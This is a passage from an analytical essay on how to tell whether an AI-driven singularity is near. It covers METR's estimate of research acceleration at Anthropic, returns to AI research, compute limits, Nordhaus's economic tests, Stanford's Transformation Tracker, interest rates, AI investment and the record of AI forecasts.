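Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, rather than how people work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, it estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of model improvement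 had probably about doubled, though an increase of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The estimate is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the acceleration may exist only for tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. For "1.9 times as fast" to mean much, each point on the index would also have to represent the same amount of progress.

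METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Research may therefore have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from training with more computing power and half from better methods. If the contribution from computing power continued at its old pace, progress from better methods had to become 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

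Even 2.8 is far below what the staff report. Those with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are compatible if AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at work that used to take 70 per cent of their time and doesn't speed up the rest. The staff could also be overestimating their gains, as the programmers in the trial did.

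The evidence from OpenAI points to a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a rate of increase of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17 per cent faster, and the two periods overlap, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

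A second estimate comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. If doubling both people and computing power would double a team's output, and each contributes a fixed share, the two answers agree only if the agents raise output by about 23 per cent. The questions were hypothetical, and a team could not reorganise much in three months, but people who believed that agents made their team several times as productive should have offered far more.

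Anthropic's research has therefore probably accelerated substantially, but the case for a doubling across the industry is weak. Acceleration also does not prove that there is a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four public measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models caused it, and people had largely invented those before agents could do much research.

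### Whether each gain makes the next one harder

The third quantity determines whether a speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Economists and AI forecasters often call it r, the returns to research. In the version that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought used in 2025, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling in efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI work.

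Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The next doubling requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but effort now accumulates twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. In the growth equation, p is 2 − 1/r. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

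| r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | About 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% shorter | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At an r of 1.2, the loop runs away in the mathematical sense, but the thousandfold gain still takes more than half as long as it would without acceleration. At an r of 0.7, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last because AI researchers cannot keep up with the growing difficulty of their work.

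Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with past growth in effort. If algorithms doubled in efficiency six times while total effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented, and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

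These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so they don't show whether the loop would run away. They also come from a time when people did the research. In addition, r should eventually fall as software approaches the best that any program could do. If r started at 1.2 and fell by 0.05 with every doubling, the acceleration would end after four doublings, a sixteenfold gain.

### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

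Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could stay fast for long, because good ideas get harder to find. His main evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a self-improving machine faces the same problem as human engineers.

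Bloom and colleagues' finding is solid, but it does not show that r is below 1. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over four decades in which chip density doubled about 20 times, so r for chips was about 5. Research became far less productive per person, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of chip density. If better chips had automatically produced proportionately more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. No such feedback loop existed, because twice as many transistors did not give a company twice as many engineers, but AI research might create one.

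Thorstad's second argument is less vulnerable to this reply. He argues that even if computing power or efficiency grows exponentially, intelligence may grow much more slowly. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. Chess ratings are a poor example, though, because their scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds.

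Good's loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, which neither chess ratings nor chip density measures. Doubling the number of AI researchers of the same quality could increase research output without increasing anyone's intelligence. Thorstad is still right that forecasts of a very large explosion depend on r staying above 1 for a long time, far beyond the range of any data. A short burst of acceleration would not match what Good described or what most people mean by "singularity".

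### Computing power as a ceiling

The estimates of r also assume that computing power for experiments grows along with the number of researchers, as it did in the past. In a loop that runs on a fixed set of chips, only the number of researchers grows. If labour and computing power contributed equally to research, as the earlier calculation for OpenAI's teams assumed, doubling the AI researchers alone would raise research output by 41 per cent instead of 100 per cent. A runaway would then require an r above 2 instead of above 1, so with an r of 1.2 the loop would fade.

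Davidson replied in 2025 that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same number of chips can run more experiments. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. These are good reasons to expect computing power to limit progress less than the number of chips suggests. They are weaker if some discoveries appear only in very large training runs, because companies keep making those runs larger.

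Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are, but if it is above 1, there is no fixed limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from the staff and computing budgets of four AI companies. One version of their model gave 2.58, while another, which allowed for experiments growing as leading models grew, gave roughly zero. The same data thus support either no limit or a hard one, depending on what counts as an experiment. In a July 2026 post for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham described a new model of whether AI research could accelerate itself.

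Events at OpenAI suggest that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, security restrictions on Astra cut the computing power used for experiments with that class of model by 59.2 per cent in a week. In the same week, the computing power used for other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of that cut. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run on the chips. OpenAI also expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

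Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as seeing no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, whether from algorithms, data or computing power. METR was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times as it learned more. The two findings can both be true, because chips may be scarce enough that every team wants more, but not so scarce that research stops speeding up. If chips did limit research, the limit would not necessarily be permanent, because companies keep buying more, but the loop could go little faster than the new chips arrived.

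### Signs that the loop is closing

A single boost from better tools would at first look like a closing loop. If AI doubled the pace of research and then gave no further speed-up, progress would continue at twice the old rate. In a closing loop, better models would raise the speed-up again, perhaps from twofold to threefold and then fivefold, without a matching increase in people or chips. People should also intervene less often in long tasks, and more of the central ideas should come from the models.

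If AI completed a growing share of research tasks but progress did not speed up further, that would be evidence against a closing loop. For example, if OpenAI's agents went from completing 46 per cent of short tasks to 90 per cent, and models at both companies still improved at about today's pace, bottlenecks would be offsetting the time saved. This could change once AI removed the last bottleneck, so the result would show that the loop was not closing at that time but would not rule out its closing later.

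Only AI companies can run the cleanest experiment, which is to randomly assign research projects to teams using last year's agents and teams using this year's, with equal numbers of people and chips. Outsiders would then score the results without knowing which team produced them. Unlike surveys and counts of code, repeating this with each generation of agents would show whether better AI keeps producing better research.

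Outsiders can follow several weaker signs. They can apply Epoch AI's curve test to released models. They can also watch public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible and publish their improvements. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at the price of renting computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. But the price would also rise if ordinary customers used more AI.

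Benchmarks of released models can miss an acceleration because companies use their best models internally first. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back within the old trend's margin of error. The case for continuing acceleration rests largely on internal models whose scores METR could see.

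Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

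In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's margin of error was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data could not support the distinction that the public wording suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

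## Economic definitions and the indicators that test them

Economic definitions rely on output, wages, interest rates and investment. Most of those figures come from statistical offices and markets that AI companies do not control, whereas much of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies doing the research, and outsiders can check only part of that evidence.

### How large a jump

The broadest economic definition in use is "transformative AI". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes it as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but vastly faster.

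The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is hard to turn into a threshold. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a 1.7-fold rise in Britain's output per person between 1760 and 1840, which is less than 0.7 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise in Japan's between 1945 and 1970, or 9.6 per cent a year. A threshold set at Britain's growth rate would therefore count Japan's post-war boom as a singularity, though nobody calls it one. The Industrial Revolution mattered because growth continued for the next two centuries, and nobody can check within a few years of a new boom whether its growth will last that long.

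Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double in less than four years, compared with about 23 years at the recent world rate of 3 per cent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year.

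A growth threshold must also specify which economy it applies to and how long the growth must last. Guyana's output grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 because of new oil fields, not a singularity. Davidson avoids this problem by using world output, but neither threshold includes a minimum duration.

### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus starts from the point that faster computers need not make the whole economy grow faster. Producing food or houses still takes labour, energy and materials, so cheap computation helps only as far as it can replace them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, as with researchers and chips.

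Suppose capital receives a third of national income and labour two thirds, and the price of capital halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much capital per worker. They spend more on capital in total even though each unit is cheaper, and capital's share of income rises to 37 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and the share falls to 30 per cent. At exactly 1, the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out and the share stays at a third.

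The model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", and its central equation is

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income and h is the yearly improvement in how much each unit of capital can do. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero as capital improves, and growth falls to the growth rate of the labour force. Computers could keep improving forever but would eventually make no difference to growth. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 100 per cent, and labour stops limiting growth. Output then funds more capital, and each new unit produces more than the last, so growth speeds up every year.

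In Nordhaus's simulation, the labour force is constant, the elasticity is 1.25 and the productivity of capital rises by 10 per cent a year. Growth takes off after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200 per cent a year in year 80, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, because a small share of an enormous output can be worth more than a large share of today's output.

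The date depends heavily on the elasticity. Nordhaus finds that growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share passes about 80 per cent. Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. Raising capital's share from a third to 80 per cent takes a 64-fold increase in effective capital per worker if the elasticity is 2, a 33,000-fold increase if it is 1.25, and a more than eight-billion-fold increase if it is 1.1.

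Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant. The model therefore describes a different route from Good's intelligence explosion, which depends on feedback within AI research. Once capital earns nearly all income, the growth rate rises roughly exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, which stays finite at every date.

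A limited supply of land or other natural resources would change the result. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy in which machines can replace workers but landowners receive 5 per cent of income. Growth eventually stops accelerating, but automation multiplies the steady rate by about 13, so an economy that used to grow by 2 per cent a year would grow by about 27 per cent. It would meet Nordhaus's criterion but not the growth-rate definition, because its doubling times would stop shrinking.

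Nordhaus also looked for acceleration on the demand side. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, the most productive industries would come to dominate the economy. Using American data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, he found that spending tended to shift slightly away from these goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards them would only have raised growth to the rate of the fastest-growing industry.

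### Six tests and a date around 2100

Nordhaus derived six tests from the production side of his model and applied them to the United States.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour would be above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it reliably | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would rise | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
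| Capital's share of income would rise | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital would grow faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital would be a growing part of all capital | Growing, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures would be missing rapid productivity growth | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Negative |

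The last test addresses the belief, held by some people in Silicon Valley, that official statistics were missing a productivity boom. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

For the two positive tests, he calculated when the trends would reach the level at which growth takes off in his model. Capital's share was about 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 points a year, which would bring it to 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. His summary table gives "100 years" for the same test, although 2100 was only 83 years away. He found that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent.

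The date around 2100 comes from extending a straight line, even though the forecast is of an acceleration. A curve that flattens out near 100 per cent, as a share must, gives almost the same date if it starts with the same slope. A bigger weakness is that the trend covers only about 15 years. Commenters in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-run data and a more opinionated model than Roodman's.

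The results for elasticity and capital's share are hard to reconcile. Trammell and Korinek write that the elasticity today is not above 1, and *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (Chilarescu, 2021) cites evidence that it most likely lies between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole economy. With an elasticity that low, better capital should have reduced capital's share, but the share rose. The rise may therefore have had little to do with machines replacing workers.

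Housing and market power could explain much of the rise in capital's share. When rents go up in a crowded city, a larger share of national income goes to property owners even though no machine has replaced a worker. Company owners can gain in the same way when a firm with few competitors raises its prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats this objection as unresolved and adds that the elasticity may not be a stable property of an economy. Nordhaus had already said that his figures for the rise were probably an upper bound.

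Nordhaus (2021), the published version with the same title, also concludes that the singularity is not near, but a little more cautiously. *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the paper's opening, quotes him as calling this conclusion "tentative" and saying that his tests "can give early warning signs". Stanford's list of the six published tests matches the 2017 draft. Some summaries of the published paper still list tests of whether capital goods were becoming cheaper and wages were accelerating, which come from a 2015 version.

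### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a Transformation Tracker, a monthly scoreboard of American data based on Nordhaus's six tests. It keeps three of them: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity growth because official accounts exclude it by definition, but plans to add it back using its own measure of the benefits those accounts miss.

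The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output for a different reason. Nobody can be sure which way it should move. While companies build data centres that don't yet earn much, capital grows faster than output and the ratio rises. If automation then succeeds, each unit of capital produces more and more, and the ratio falls. Nordhaus expected a rise because he adjusted capital for quality, so that a machine twice as productive counts as two machines. With that adjustment, better machines add to capital as well as output, and the later fall disappears.

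The lab also added its own indicators. One of the more useful ones measures how much of the money spent on a product, across its whole supply chain, goes to owners of capital rather than workers. For electronics, a figure of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines without any paid labour. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines could reproduce themselves but people still provided many services, output could grow very fast while labour's share of the whole economy stayed constant. The change would show up in capital's share of spending on electronics but not in its overall share.

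On 1 July 2026, the lab's twelve indicators had these grades:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of labour productivity; growth of total factor productivity; capital's share in the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth of energy use |
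| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's overall judgement was that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier edition, the Takeoff Tracker, had graded the interest rate neutral and all the other indicators the same. The lab warned that even indicators consistent with a take-off do not prove that one is coming.

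The lab assigns the grades by a fixed statistical rule. For each indicator, it uses data from about 1997 to 2019 to estimate a trend and the usual size and persistence of fluctuations around it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 in which the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend level, and compares the indicator's actual one-year average with the simulations. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

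If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve indicators should be at or above the 80th percentile by chance, but six were. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach that level by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but they overlap. For example, three of the six concern software or computing equipment, so a single investment boom could raise all three.

The lab holds the comparison flat at the 2010 level because it wants a long rise to count as evidence. A share that rises by 0.3 points every year will be 4.8 points above its 2010 level in 2026 without ever speeding up. The lab's notes describe both indicators graded "strong" as continuing their historical upward trends. These indicators are consistent with Nordhaus's slow route to a singularity, but they do not show that anything changed when modern AI arrived.

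### The productivity figures of 2026

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. Some people see the faster growth as the first economic benefit of AI. Stanford's tracker still rates productivity as neutral, probably because its comparison period includes the internet boom of the late 1990s.

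Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, doubts that AI caused the rise. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he points out that output has grown at about its earlier pace while annual growth in labour input has slowed by 1.3 percentage points. He thinks companies have since let go of surplus workers they kept during the pandemic, which raises output per hour once, without any new technology. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 to 5 per cent a year.

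A second measure supports him. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent.

Luck also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million real conversations with Claude. None of the six predicted where productivity had accelerated or where growth in hours had fallen. The extent to which an industry had kept surplus workers did predict where growth in hours had fallen.

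These results are good evidence against a large effect of AI by 2024, the last year with detailed figures for productivity by industry. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because agents that can finish a day's work appeared after 2024. Luck accepts that AI may already be affecting companies in ways that national data cannot yet show.

The dispute already affects public budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began including productivity gains from AI in its main forecast. Luck calculates that if the recent acceleration proves temporary, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years than forecasters expect.

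### What interest rates can show

Markets might react to a coming economic singularity before output does. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) should rise if people expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. They add that real rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because people have no reason to save for a future they won't live to see. High real rates could therefore be a sign of transformative AI, but they wouldn't show whether investors expect it to go well.

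Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that real interest rates would fall to zero in a singularity. This is hard to reconcile with his own equations, in which each unit of capital eventually produces 10 per cent more every year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that interest rates would rise with the return on capital, and Stanford's lab assumes the same.

How much real interest rates should rise depends on how confident investors are that growth will accelerate. Suppose people's spending will grow by 2 per cent a year for eight years and then by 20 per cent a year for two. Under the simplest standard assumption, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. If investors were certain of this growth, the ten-year real rate would rise by a little over three percentage points. If they gave it only a 10 per cent chance, the rate would rise by about 0.3 points, which ordinary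 changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide.

Wachter and Wachter also find that the effect could be small. In their model, AI brings occasional large jumps in productivity at unpredictable times. Once AI dominates the economy, the prospect of further jumps raises the safe interest rate by half a percentage point under their main assumption about risk aversion. The increase is nearly two points if people are not very risk-averse and less than 0.1 points if they are very risk-averse.

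Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, so lenders would ask for less compensation for default risk. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could cancel 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in American rates. Under their main assumption, investors could expect enormous growth while government bond yields rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. A large rise in real rates would be worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that investors expect nothing unusual.

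### What AI investment implies

Investment may be more informative because companies lose money if they are wrong. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI capital must become for this spending to pay off.

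They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, the five companies owned about $620 billion of capital. In the model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so if AI becomes m times as productive, the companies want m times as much. Buying it in the first year and replacing a quarter of it in each of the next three costs

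620 × (1.75m − 0.75) billion dollars

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 gives an m of about 2.7. The companies are therefore behaving as if AI capital will be about 2.7 times as productive as before.

The result depends heavily on the estimate for 2027, which no company has confirmed. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a factor of just under 2.

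Wachter and Wachter then consider two more possible jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, and give each an even chance.

| Scenario | Extra jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter set the probabilities at an even chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they had estimated them. The table therefore does not show that investors see a 25 per cent chance of a singularity.

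Their "singularity" is also much milder than Nordhaus's. An extra 58 per cent over seven years is 6.8 per cent a year, which is less than half of his 20 per cent even with ordinary growth added. Growth could come close to 20 per cent for a single year if both jumps arrived in that year, which is another reason for a criterion to specify how long the growth has to last.

The growth estimate for the years after 2030 is based on share prices. American companies pay dividends of about 1 per cent of their market value, and investors are assumed to want a real return of 8 per cent, so dividends must grow by about 7 per cent a year to make up the difference. This probably overstates the growth investors expect, because companies also return a lot of money by buying back their own shares.

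Investment shows what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the companies that laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. AI companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win a market that cannot support all of them. Still, AI spending in 2026 is on course for 2.4 per cent of American output, compared with about 1.5 per cent at the peak of the telecommunications boom, which is good evidence that the companies expect something large.

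### Whether economic data would come too late

Nordhaus thought that a singularity would "flash warning signals", because in his model capital's share of income rises for decades before growth takes off. But the model assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, never changes, and a new kind of AI might change it suddenly. If machines went from being unable to do most jobs to doing them cheaply within a few years, past estimates of the elasticity would be a poor guide.

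Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that would show no warning signs even without a sudden invention. In it, robots able to do any job already exist but cost too much to build. As the economy grows, wages rise, and eventually a robot becomes cheaper than a worker. If capital receives a third of income and a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million, companies start building robots once capital exceeds $500,000 per worker.

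Until that point, growth and capital's share are constant, and the elasticity between labour and ordinary equipment is exactly 1. Afterwards, growth accelerates and labour's share falls towards zero. None of Nordhaus's tests would have given a clear positive result in the year before the change. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

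Collecting the data takes less time than this objection might suggest. Statistical offices publish first estimates of output within weeks of the end of a quarter, although they later revise these estimates and take longer to publish detailed industry figures. If annual growth jumped from 2 to 10 per cent in January, a one-year average like Stanford's would show about 6 per cent by the end of June. Most of the delay would come earlier, while AI companies used their best systems internally and other businesses worked out how to use the systems they could buy.

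The lab at Stanford chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators", accepting some delay in exchange for reliability. It reasoned that a real transformation must eventually appear in the direct measures. A developer can choose a favourable benchmark or harness, but it has no similar way to make a national economy grow by 20 per cent. Growth that fast would also have to show up in tax receipts, electricity use and the physical quantity of goods, which different organisations record.

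Figures that are hard to fake can still be easy to misread, as the arguments over labour productivity and capital's share show. Interest rates and investment can move early because they depend on expectations, but this also means that unjustified optimism can move them. Output is much harder to inflate with optimism, particularly over several years and across many countries. If world output grew by 20 per cent a year for three years, Nordhaus's singularity would clearly have arrived, even if economists still disagreed about whether AI had caused it.

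## Designing a test before the event

Three years of 20 per cent growth would settle the question only after the event, and some people doubt that anyone could settle it sooner. Bostrom compares a singularity to falling into a black hole. He says, in a remark quoted by The Week, that the traveller glides over the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, and yet "everything still seems the same as before". Anil Seth told Live Science that people will identify the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he said, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so the impression of being at a critical point is very poor evidence of being at one.

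Seth is right about the impression that exponential growth gives. If something doubles every year, the next ten years will add 1,024 times as much as the last ten did, whatever the starting year. But only exponential growth looks the same from every point. If doubling times are shrinking, anyone who has recorded them can see that this year differs from earlier ones.

Bostrom's comparison also allows a test. The traveller feels nothing at the horizon, but she can calculate when she will cross it if she knows the black hole's mass and her distance from it. Nobody has such a formula for a singularity, so people have to agree on an observable condition instead. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Such a surprise would be hard to date in advance, but people could still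 recognise the event afterwards if they had agreed beforehand what to look for.

### Testing for unpredictability

Nobody can check the unpredictability definition directly before a singularity. But if an unforeseeable period is close, forecasts about AI should be getting worse, so this is one possible warning sign.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable assessment of forecasts for the end of 2025. The first two rows of the table come from Epoch AI and the others from Todd.

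| Subject | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
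| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was the median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. A later panel came closer but still underestimated the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

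These errors are large, but they don't show that errors are growing. Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress in 2022, when 169 people took part in a tournament described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI scored significantly higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Those forecasts covered up to three years, while Epoch AI's covered about one, so comparing the two sets cannot show a trend.

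The choice of forecasters also matters. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, higher than most of his fellow panellists did. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review had correctly predicted 40 per cent for the end of 2025. If researchers consulted one group in 2025 and the other in 2026, they could mistake the difference between the groups for a loss of predictability.

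Forecasts that are always wrong in the same direction also don't show that events are unpredictable, because forecasters can correct for a consistent error. Todd identified two mistakes behind his early forecasts and says that he did better after correcting them. He had assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he had underrated how fast scores rise once they leave the bottom of a scale. On a steady logarithmic trend, a score takes as long to rise from 10 to 20 per cent as from 2 to 4 per cent.

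Some forecasters erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four all predicted too much too soon, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are not a fair sample of all predictions, but they show that people looking back can conclude that forecasters were too cautious or too bold, depending on whose forecasts they remember.

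Faster growth also makes forecast errors larger, even when the forecaster's skill stays the same. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the doubling time of METR's horizon by 10 per cent. If the true doubling time is 7.2 months, a one-year forecast of the horizon will be 10 per cent too low. If it is 3.6 months, the forecast will be 19 per cent too low.

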